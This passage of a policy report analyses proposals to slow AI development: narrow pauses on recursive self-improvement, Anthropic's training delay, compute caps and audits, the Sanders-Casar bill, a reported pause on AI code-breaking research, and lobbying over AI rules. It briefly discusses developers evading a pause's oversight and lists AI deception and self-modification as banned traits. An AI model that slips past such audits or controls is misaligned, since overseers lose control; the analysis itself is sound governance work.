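It would be shorter if the freed resources went elsewhere. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of a company that uses 64 per cent of its computing power for research on making models more capable and 19 per cent to serve customers. After a restriction on that research, the research share falls to 19 per cent and the customer share rises to 51 per cent, about 2.7 times what it was. That would let a hospital use AI more, but it wouldn't give the hospital a better model of disease unless somebody also paid for biological data and training.

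Millidge concedes that a narrow pause is harder to enforce than a cap on computing power. The biggest training runs need large data centres, which are difficult to hide. To enforce a narrow pause, inspectors would have to monitor which data and practice tasks go into each large run. Developers could also include tasks from AI research on the grounds that they help a model with biology, and "accidentally" end up with a model capable of recursive self-improvement (RSI).

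On the other hand, companies would have less reason to resist a narrow pause, because they could still make money from AI in every other field. A general halt might destroy their business. Millidge also accepts that someone could use a powerful biology model to design viruses, but thinks that existing laws and institutions could handle this danger better than they could handle recursive self-improvement (RSI).

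### Whether AI research can be separated from other work

AI research skills are much harder to isolate than Millidge's list of permitted fields suggests. A model that can repair a hospital's software, run tests on it and work out why they failed can do much of the same for an AI experiment. In the experiments described earlier, debugging practice improved other command-line work. A developer that avoided all AI research tasks could therefore still produce a model that is better at AI research, though none of those experiments measured how much better.

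A restriction on use avoids part of this problem. A company could sell its newest coding model to hospitals while forbidding its own staff and AI agents to use it to develop the next model. However, models would keep getting better at AI research. Developers outside the restriction could use that ability immediately, and everyone else could use it once the pause ended.

It is also unclear which uses to forbid. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause but proposes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (RSI). He describes RSI as a spectrum in a passage quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). At one end, AI companies have used models for years to write code for filtering data and to make calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other, a model would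 build its successor without any human involvement or understanding. This isn't yet possible, and Amodei thinks no company should do it.

Under Amodei's proposal, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. This has an advantage over a rule about tasks, because nobody has to decide whether a particular piece of code counts as AI research until the wait is over. But the advantage holds only if the company keeps the model away from all its developers in the meantime. If they could use it for customer products, someone would still have to decide which of their work counted as AI research.

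### The wider case for restraint

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes a case for restraint that doesn't depend on separating AI research from other work. He argues that making AI safe takes time, and that humanity could be destroyed if each generation of models arrives before researchers know how to control it. He therefore wants governments and companies to be able to slow AI development when the evidence warrants it, and he calls creating this ability "building the brakes".

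The essay also describes the risks of an international slowdown, which could concentrate power over AI in a few hands or give authoritarian governments an advantage. It could also build up an "overhang" of progress that reaches society suddenly when the slowdown ends.

Carlsmith expects AI systems to do much of the work in AI safety research, because human researchers are too few and too slow. A ban on using AI for AI research would stop this work too unless the law exempted it. But some safety research also makes models more capable, so an exemption would allow some of the capability gains the pause is meant to prevent.

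Companies could also give safety research more computing power without a pause. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Li Gan, 2026) compares taking that power from customers with taking it from research on new capabilities. In simulations where developing AI at full speed had a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on reduced the chance to 51 per cent. The best rule that also cut capability research lowered it by at most one more percentage point. But the simulations limited how long any capability could be delayed, so they can't show what a long pause would achieve.

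Restraint by one developer may achieve little if its rivals carry on. Carlsmith argues that they won't necessarily do so. In an example with two countries, the chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if the first builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), 60 per cent if the second builds it, and 10 per cent if neither rushes.

Suppose the first country's government values a future it leads at 1, a shared future at 0.75, a future led by its rival at 0.5 and extinction at 0. If the rival holds back, holding back is worth 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.68, and rushing is worth 0.5. If the rival rushes, holding back is worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, and rushing is still worth 0.5, assuming the first country wins the race. The government therefore does best by making the choice it expects its rival to make. An agreement could hold under these conditions, but not if either side doubts the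 danger or expects the other to cheat.

### Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait

Anthropic announced two unilateral steps in November 2026. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first, and that no incident had prompted the delay of at least six weeks (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Anthropic also committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

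The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. It used a computer model of how AI speeds up AI research, and assumed that Anthropic delayed the training run but continued the rest of its research. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the postponement.

A simple calculation shows how six weeks can shrink to a few days. While the training run waits, researchers can still develop better methods with the models they already have. They lose only the extra help that the new model would have given them. If that model would have made research 6 per cent faster, being without it for 42 days would cost about two and a half days of research. (The 6 per cent is an illustration, not a figure from the AI Futures Project.)

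The 14-day wait applies to every new model, so its effect would grow if Anthropic kept it up. Each generation would take longer to develop, and the next would start later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. They found that the delay is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

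| Restriction | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all office work | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
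| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | Very rapid, self-reinforcing AI progress | about a year | Larsen and Dean |

These estimates aren't independent, since Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model and the same group published Larsen and Dean's proposal. The group also favours a much longer slowdown than Anthropic does. The ranking is more credible than the exact figures, because delaying one training run leaves most research untouched, while the other measures restrict research directly.

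Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His view is compatible with the estimate of 2 to 3 days, since the delay could erase much of Anthropic's lead over a competitor while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives.

### Limiting the computing power for AI research

The cap in the table is a version of the limit on research computing power that felipecalerof recommends. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect in the long run.

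Both need reliable records. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could otherwise do the forbidden research on chips that nobody monitors. Auditors would therefore check regular reports of how each company used its computing power. Dean and Larsen (2026), on the website for *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, argue that extra safeguards could keep the error in these reports to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to cheat. The auditors would still have to distinguish capabilities research from other research, so the cap doesn't avoid the problem of defining it.

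A year's delay could also use up America's lead, since Amodei puts Chinese models no more than 6 to 12 months behind in most cases. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy from and fewer advances to steal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, relies instead on America's roughly nine-to-one advantage in computing power. Chinese developers also do their own research, so the first argument shows only that China would slow down somewhat.

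### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much broader restriction, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules in place. The bill defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

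The bill also bans systems with any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and another is the capacity to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

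The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with a listed trait, with criminal penalties for reckless as well as intentional violations. Because the bans cover abilities, a hospital's diagnostic model would be illegal if it could also automate AI research, even if nobody had ever asked it to. Reason argues that the bill would therefore outlaw models already in use. When announcing the bill, its sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers.

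Casar had said in September that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and welcomed the prospect of "medical breakthroughs". This doesn't answer Reason's later objection, because a medical system built on a general model could have one of the listed traits. According to the sponsors' summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as unauthorised hacking, which might resolve the objection. But Moonshot's attempt to reduce hacking ability suggests that developers may not be able to remove enough of it.

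In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports a federal AI agency and sees arguments for a temporary pause, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (RSI) alone, thinking it might win some Republican support. Asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the broader Act, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. A narrower bill would need to define it. If the bill banned only research without human involvement, companies could keep a few people in the process and continue much as before. If it banned all use of AI in AI research, it would also cover the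 data-filtering code that models have been writing for years.

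## The 2026 pause on AI code-breaking research

The NSA's request to stop using AI to find weaknesses in encryption is much narrower than a ban on recursive self-improvement. It covers one kind of problem and, as far as anyone has reported, three companies. Neither the NSA nor the companies have publicly confirmed that a pause took place.

### What the companies and governments have confirmed

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much of the internet relies on two methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which are safe only while certain mathematical problems remain too hard to solve. A large quantum computer could solve them, so governments were already planning a move to "post-quantum" cryptography, which relies on different problems.

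On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. Their statement does not mention a pause.

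Three days earlier, the NSA had told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Its warning, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), cited discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government. British officials confirmed that there was an unpublished discovery. Nobody has said officially which systems it affects, but Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume it affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

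### What unnamed sources report

The private warnings began in the summer, according to VandeHei. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government then asked them to pause, but VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did.

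The two unnamed people who told Reuters that all three did also described rules that the NSA is considering, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*:

- People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- Companies would limit how far commercial users could use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings.

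Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| From the summer | Companies warn the government privately | Companies confirm that they reported weaknesses, but not when |
| October | Anthropic pauses | One unnamed person |
| November | Google pauses | Unnamed people |
| By 30 November | OpenAI pauses | Press reports |
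| 30 November | Anthropic publishes research on attacking post-quantum cryptography | Public |
| 2 December | NSA issues its warning | Public |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI issue their joint statement | Public |
| 6 December | Reuters reports the proposed rules | Unnamed people |

Anthropic published research on attacking encryption at the end of November, which seems odd if it had paused such work in October. It may have finished the research before October, or the pause may have covered only attacks on systems already in use. A pause limited in that way would have much smaller side effects, because research on new ciphers could continue.

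### How attacks improve encryption

Cryptographers trust a cipher more when attempts to break it have failed. NIST therefore holds open competitions in which researchers attack each other's proposals before it adopts any. In December 2025, *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2* (Liu, 2025) encouraged researchers to attack the current candidates on NIST's behalf, explaining that earlier attacks had helped NIST choose between schemes and correct design mistakes.

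One of those candidates was HAWK, a digital signature scheme used to prove that a message or website is genuine. On 14 May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, NIST advanced HAWK and eight other schemes to the third round (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round*, 2026). Ten weeks later, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) described a serious weakness in HAWK that Anthropic researchers had found using Claude Mythos Preview. The discovery took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 (Constantin, *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, 2026). HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the next day (The Hacker News, 2026).

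The flaw affected no working systems because HAWK was still a candidate. If NIST had adopted HAWK and researchers had found the flaw five years later, every organisation using it would have had to replace its signatures again. A pause that began in May 2026 could have made that outcome more likely. Human experts might still have found the flaw during the third round, but they had missed it during the previous 18 months.

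HAWK's case doesn't show that a pause would delay the move to post-quantum cryptography. NIST published its main post-quantum standards in 2024, so organisations can adopt them without waiting for the current competition to end. AI discoveries have so far sped up the move. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to convert their systems by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. By comparison, *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* describes an order that requires important government systems to change how they exchange keys by the end of 2030 and their signatures by the end of 2031.

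The greater danger is that organisations will rush to adopt new ciphers while the best available tools for testing them go unused. Anthropic's November research concerned lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of NIST's main standards. According to *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026), a group of independent cryptographers concluded that the proposed attack would need more computation than attacks already known against those standards. That finding is reassuring, but it was possible only because someone had looked for an attack.

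A pause limited to ciphers in use would avoid most of this side effect by leaving researchers free to attack the replacements. But the exemption would become more dangerous as organisations adopted those replacements. By the early 2030s, an attack on lattice-based cryptography could do as much damage as an attack on RSA could now.

### The case against slowing the research

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts that companies should disclose dangerous findings carefully and give people time to respond. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) distinguishes this from slowing the research. Goldwasser argues that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few companies, so a pause may leave defenders unaware of a weakness that an adversary finds anyway. Goldwasser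 co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument doesn't depend on its success.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, also opposes the proposed rules. Castro (2026) argues for the foundation in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limiting the search for flaws would leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, which would have encrypted communications while government agencies held keys to read them. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious vulnerability, and the administration eventually abandoned the system.

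The Clipper Chip shows the value of letting outsiders test a design before people depend on it, but it is less useful for deciding whether companies should look for attacks on ciphers that billions of people already use.

Castro's other example is more relevant to the proposed first look. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 exposed the NSA's efforts to undermine encryption, including its influence over a NIST standard for generating keys, which NIST later withdrew. The NSA both breaks foreign codes and protects American systems, so it could have a reason to keep a new weakness secret and use it. But in this case, according to VandeHei, it issued a public warning sooner than the companies had expected.

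### The security case for the pause

The case for a pause rests on the difference between a broken cipher and an ordinary software flaw. A company can often fix a software flaw within days, but replacing a cipher takes years because manufacturers build it into hardware and other companies' systems have to switch too. Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026), in *CryptanalysisBench*, also point out that a single attack can defeat every system that uses the cipher and expose past messages. The NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later.

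Defenders may therefore gain little at first from the details of an attack, because they can start replacing a cipher once they know that it is weak. A thief who steals the method, however, can use it immediately. Some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the AI companies' work, according to VandeHei, and a pause limits how much there is to steal.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly supported government control of this research the day after the joint statement. He called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how companies do such work and who sees the results. But he described encryption as a special case, so his comments don't imply support for similar control over other AI research.

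Altman and Goldwasser agree that companies should not simply publish a working attack on a cipher in use. They disagree about whether the search for one should continue. That depends mainly on how soon someone else would find an attack.

### How code-breaking ability could leak

General AI models had become good at code-breaking before the reported pauses began. Fluri and colleagues tested five models on 191 cryptographic schemes, mostly from past NIST competitions. An attack counted only if it worked when a program ran it against fresh secret data.

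Researchers already knew of practical attacks on 49 of the schemes. Claude Mythos 5 broke 42 of these, and GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, broke 32. Some models may have reproduced published attacks from their training data, but Fluri and colleagues examined how the models had reached their answers and found that those answers often relied on different weaknesses or variants. Mythos 5 and another Claude model independently broke a scheme called SpoC with an attack that seems new.

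The models did far worse on the other 142 schemes, for which nobody had found a practical attack. Each model broke between 6 and 12 of them at full strength. The test therefore shows that a pause can't remove code-breaking ability from models already available to the public, but it doesn't show that those models threaten the encryption most people use.

Coding agents could also help without any new mathematics. An RSA key includes a large number made by multiplying two primes, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the secret key. In 2020, researchers found the primes of an 829-bit number from a public set of RSA challenges. Coding agents might make such attacks cheaper by adapting existing software to run on graphics chips, work that is mostly ordinary programming.

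The amount of work needed to factor a number n with the best known general method is roughly proportional to

exp(1.92 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3))

By this formula, a 1,024-bit number takes about 200 times as much work to factor as an 829-bit one. Better software and more chips could plausibly make up that difference and threaten 1,024-bit keys, which some older systems still use. But the 2,048-bit keys now common on the internet would take about a billion times as much work to break as 1,024-bit ones. Better programming can't make up a difference that large, so only a new mathematical method or a quantum computer would threaten those keys.

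A complete ban on code-breaking research would therefore have to cover some ordinary engineering and apply to developers other than the three that reportedly paused.

The new methods are more likely to be rediscovered through general progress in mathematics. A model that gets better at proving theorems about prime numbers may also get better at attacking ciphers based on primes, and nobody has asked companies to stop improving their models' mathematical ability. Foreign developers are also free to continue. If Chinese models are 6 to 12 months behind, as Amodei estimates, Chinese researchers could make similar discoveries during 2027, although the American companies' secrecy might slow them down.

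### How much time a pause could buy

A rule of thumb from the mathematician Michele Mosca helps to show what a delay would be worth. Data is at risk if it has to stay secret for longer than the cipher protecting it will last:

years of exposure = years the data must stay secret + years until the new cipher is in use − years until an attack works

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, it needs 4 years to change its encryption, and an attack will work in 8 years. Records that it encrypts just before it finishes the change will be exposed for 10 + 4 − 8 = 6 years. A one-year pause with no leakage would reduce this to 5 years.

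If four fifths of the progress leaked, roughly as in Moonshot's attempt to reduce hacking ability, the same pause would delay the attack by only about two and a half months. It would then do more harm than good if it set back the hospital's change of encryption by three months, perhaps because researchers found a flaw in the new cipher later than they would have otherwise. In general, a pause reduces exposure only if

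length of pause × (1 − leakage) > delay to the new encryption

A short pause could therefore help organisations that are changing their encryption quickly, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. It would do less for organisations that treat it as a reason to wait.

### The encryption export controls of the 1990s

Reuters reports that a clearance requirement would be the most stringent American restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s. At that time, the United States classed strong encryption as a munition. Companies could sell it freely at home but needed a licence to export it. From 1992, they could easily get permission to export mass-market software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter.

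Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 128-bit cipher has about 300 trillion trillion times as many as a 40-bit one. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez used spare computers to break a message protected by a 40-bit key in eight days.

The controls also weakened security inside the United States. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a 128-bit version to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. Many Americans used the weaker version because it was easier to get. Other companies sold only a weaker version to avoid the expense of maintaining two.

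Some of the damage outlasted the rules. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weakened keys and that attackers could trick up-to-date browsers into using them.

The government gradually relaxed the controls and, in January 2000, removed most of them for ordinary commercial products. By then foreign companies were selling strong encryption, and free programs such as PGP had spread around the world. A federal appeals court had ruled in 1999 that the restrictions on publishing encryption source code violated freedom of speech. Online shopping had given banks and retailers a reason to want strong encryption everywhere, and software companies had campaigned for the change.

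The controls were meant to contain finished products that anyone could copy, whereas the 2026 pause reportedly covers research that requires scarce models and a lot of computing power. The pause should therefore be easier to enforce for a while. It also restricts attacks on encryption rather than encryption itself, so it doesn't directly weaken anyone's security.

The proposed limits on commercial users are more like the old controls. An AI company might have to offer a full version of its model to approved cryptographers and a restricted version to everyone else. If checking users proved too expensive, it might restrict them all, as some software companies did in the 1990s. A programmer testing a bank's encryption could then lose a useful tool, and this harm would be separate from that of the legitimate requests any filter blocks by mistake.

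Requiring clearances could also exclude many of the people who test new ciphers. The US government normally grants clearances only to American citizens, while NIST's competitions depend on researchers from many countries. Fluri's co-authors included three researchers at Anthropic and others at universities in Switzerland, Germany and Israel. Joint work of this kind would be hard to continue if the rules covered it.

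### How to tell whether the pause stayed narrow

The wording of any final rules will provide early evidence. A narrow rule would name the ciphers or methods it covered, exempt tests of proposed standards and set a date for review. A rule that covered any use of AI to study cryptography would be closer to the broad restrictions on virus research, which also applied to work on treatments.

Side effects on cryptography should show up in NIST's current competition, where the remaining schemes and many of the attacks on them are public. If researchers reported far fewer AI-assisted attacks after October 2026, while AI-assisted papers in other branches of mathematics kept increasing, the pause would be a likely cause. If the three companies also published fewer mathematics papers, the pause might have spread to neighbouring research. But publication counts alone could mislead, because companies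 may continue the research and keep the results secret. Auditors with access to the companies' records could check how much computing power and how many researchers each company had moved from cryptography to other work, and what that work was.

Repeating Fluri and colleagues' test on new models would help measure leakage. If the paused companies' models kept getting better at breaking ciphers without being trained to, the cause would probably be general progress. Similar gains in other developers' models would show how little the pause was delaying AI code-breaking. The most important sign would be someone else independently finding the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping secret, but an intelligence agency that found them would be unlikely to announce it.

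## How spillover arguments are used in lobbying

Companies, trade groups and campaigners all cite spillovers when they argue about AI rules. Opponents of regulation argue that AI has many uses, so governments should regulate the harmful ones and not the models themselves. They also warn that a rule on one use will discourage innovation in others, and that a pause will delay cures and other benefits. Supporters of broad pauses argue that narrow rules don't fully work because progress on permitted uses carries over to restricted ones.

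These arguments all depend on how closely uses of AI are linked, so we can test them. A good spillover claim identifies the link, such as shared customers or a shared model, and estimates, at least roughly, how large the effect is. It also has to apply to the proposed rule. An argument against limits on large models, for example, is irrelevant to a ban on face recognition in schools.

| Argument | What it assumes | What someone would have to measure |
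|---|---|---|
| Regulate uses, not models | A rule on a harmful use prevents most of the harm and barely affects other uses | How much harm continues despite the rule |
| A rule on one use chills the rest | Uses share customers, research or models | How much the other uses slow down |
| A pause delays cures | Medicine depends on the models the pause covers | How long the delay lasts and how many patients it affects |
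| Narrow rules leak | Permitted work produces the restricted ability | What share of the progress leaks |

### OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels

The European Union's draft AI Act placed its strictest duties, short of outright bans, on a list of "high-risk" uses such as hiring and grading students. In 2022, EU legislators were considering whether to count a general model as high-risk too, because it could be put to these uses. That September, OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page white paper opposing the idea. OpenAI acknowledged that people could put GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, to high-risk uses, but argued that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system."

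OpenAI could make this argument because it controlled how people used GPT-3. Customers reached the model through the company's interface, so OpenAI could review applications and stop repeated abuse. It would turn away a customer who wanted GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job, but might accept one who wanted help writing the job advert.

This argument, like others for regulating uses, is sound for hiring but weaker for hacking. It also fails for models that anyone can download, because their developers can't review users as OpenAI did.

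The white paper also made more specific requests. One draft exempted developers who ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had "sufficient reasons" to expect misuse. OpenAI pointed out that this rewarded developers for not looking for misuse, and proposed exempting those who regularly checked for it and acted on what they found. It also asked that safety fixes not trigger a new official assessment.

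Another OpenAI request argued that the draft could discourage beneficial uses of AI. The draft covered systems for "assessing students", which OpenAI feared could include a tool that helps teachers write test questions. Teachers would then benefit less from advances in AI. The objection fits the draft's wording, and the link between the rule and the harm to teachers is clear, but OpenAI didn't estimate how much teachers would lose.

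*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), published in TIME, included the white paper and records the magazine had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to put the heaviest duties on companies that apply AI to a high-risk use, rather than on those that build general models. The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 didn't treat general models as inherently high-risk. It gave developers of "foundation models" a shorter list of duties, an approach OpenAI supported.

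"They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told TIME of OpenAI. Several of the company's requests were met, but that doesn't show its lobbying caused the changes, because much larger companies wanted them too.

TIME contrasted the lobbying with OpenAI's public calls for regulation. In May 2023 Sam Altman had told Congress that an agency should license the most powerful AI systems. The contrast is limited evidence of a double standard, because OpenAI wrote the white paper before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman's testimony. Someone could consistently want light rules for GPT-3 and licences for much more capable models. Private and public statements about the same rule at the same time would be better evidence.

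Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, complained that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but would not accept them as a legal minimum. The complaint isn't entirely fair, since the company had proposed that its exemption depend on regular checks for misuse.

### The dispute over SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill*. Developers would have had to be able to shut their models down and to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm (Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024)). In an annotated copy of the governor's veto message, Mowshowitz points out that the bill mostly required developers to have a safety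 policy, disclose it and follow it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it selected models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

This version of the uses-not-models argument applies poorly to SB 1047. The bill put duties on the developer of a model, so a developer wouldn't have needed a new safety plan each time somebody asked for a recipe. It was also meant to prevent catastrophes, including attacks with chemical or biological weapons, which rules on use would do little to deter.

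Newsom also made a leakage argument, warning that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. This is plausible, particularly for models of biology, but it is a reason to add rules for small models. It counts against rules for large models only if those rules make people less careful about other models. Newsom suggested they might, writing that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", but he offered no evidence.

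The bill's opponents in industry relied more on the chill argument. OpenAI (2024) wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would "slow the pace of innovation" and drive engineers out of California. The letter quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, who feared that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in the state. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, Wiener replied that the bill covered every company doing business in California, so moving wouldn't help. But companies could still have withheld their models.

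OpenAI gave no estimate of the slowdown, and much of its letter was about who should make the rules. It supported federal regulation of the most advanced models and suggested that states pass targeted laws on problems such as biased hiring and deepfakes.

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047 in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024). It was especially worried about small businesses and startups that build products on open models. The bill would rarely have applied to startups directly, because hardly any spend $100 million on training a model. But if fear of liability led a developer to stop releasing a free model, startups that build on it would suffer, which would be a genuine spillover through a shared model.

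The main economic figure in the Chamber's letter is McKinsey's estimate that generative AI will contribute $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. SB 1047 would have cost that much only if it had stopped generative AI altogether. If it had reduced the benefits by 1 per cent, the loss would have been $26 billion to $44 billion a year, and if it had reduced them by 0.01 per cent, $260 million to $440 million. The case against the bill depends on the size of that reduction, which the Chamber didn't estimate.

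### The 2026 debate over state and federal law

The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has made the most explicit case for regulating uses. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes people who hurt someone with a hammer, but has no special rules for making one. Likewise, governments didn't regulate the technical protocols that run the internet, only what people did with them. Perault adds that rules on building models would hurt startups, which can't afford as many lawyers as large companies can.

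The hammer analogy works for fraud, where a court can punish the offender and compensate the victim, but it works less well when the harm is too large to compensate or the offender is too hard to find. Governments regulate how companies make explosives, aircraft and medicines partly because punishing someone after a disaster isn't enough. A general model also differs from a hammer because training it to write software can make it better at hacking.

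By 2026 the same distinction had become a way to divide power between the states and the federal government. State legislators introduced more than 700 AI bills in 2025, according to Digital Health Insights. That December the president issued an executive order, citing concern that a patchwork of state laws could slow innovation (National Governors Association's *In Summary*). In March 2026 the White House proposed that Congress override state laws that impose "undue burdens". Under the proposal, states could still protect children and prosecute fraud, but couldn't regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

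Two drafts in Congress would also have limited state laws, but both added federal rules for models:

- A House draft in June would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of four leading developers twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports opposition from unions and consumer advocates. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).
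- A Senate draft in September would have let the federal government block unsafe models and given AI companies a duty of care, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

An article in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, argues that state rules on AI in schools, healthcare or policing need not affect the underlying technology. The figures earlier in this report support this. If a state has 5 per cent of world demand for a use that makes up 20 per cent of all AI demand, banning that use there removes 1 per cent of total demand and slows other uses by about 0.3 per cent. The effect could be larger if developers changed their models for everyone to avoid maintaining a separate version for one state, as some software companies did under the encryption controls of the 1990s.

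### When uses can be both separable and linked

People who want governments to regulate uses of AI rather than models assume that uses are separable, so that a government can stop fraud without disturbing medicine. Many of them also argue that restricting one use would chill others, which assumes that uses are linked. The two arguments are often compatible, though they appear to conflict.

Both can be true if they concern different rules. A rule that slowed the development of general models by 5 per cent would slow other uses by about 3 per cent, ten times as much as the state ban in the example. Perault's position is consistent because the rules Perault expects to harm startups apply to models, while the rules Perault prefers apply to conduct.

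The two claims can also both be true, but of different uses. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* would let states police harmful uses such as fraud and discrimination, but warns that limits on using AI for cyber defence would help attackers. Fraud may well be easy to separate from legitimate uses even though defence is hard to separate from attack. But then "regulate uses" is poor advice for cybersecurity, since a rule against using AI to find flaws would also stop defenders from finding them.

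The Roadmap goes further and claims that AI adds no new cyber risk overall because it helps both attackers and defenders. But a technology can help both sides unequally, as the slow replacement of weak ciphers shows, and a16z gives no measurements to support the claim.

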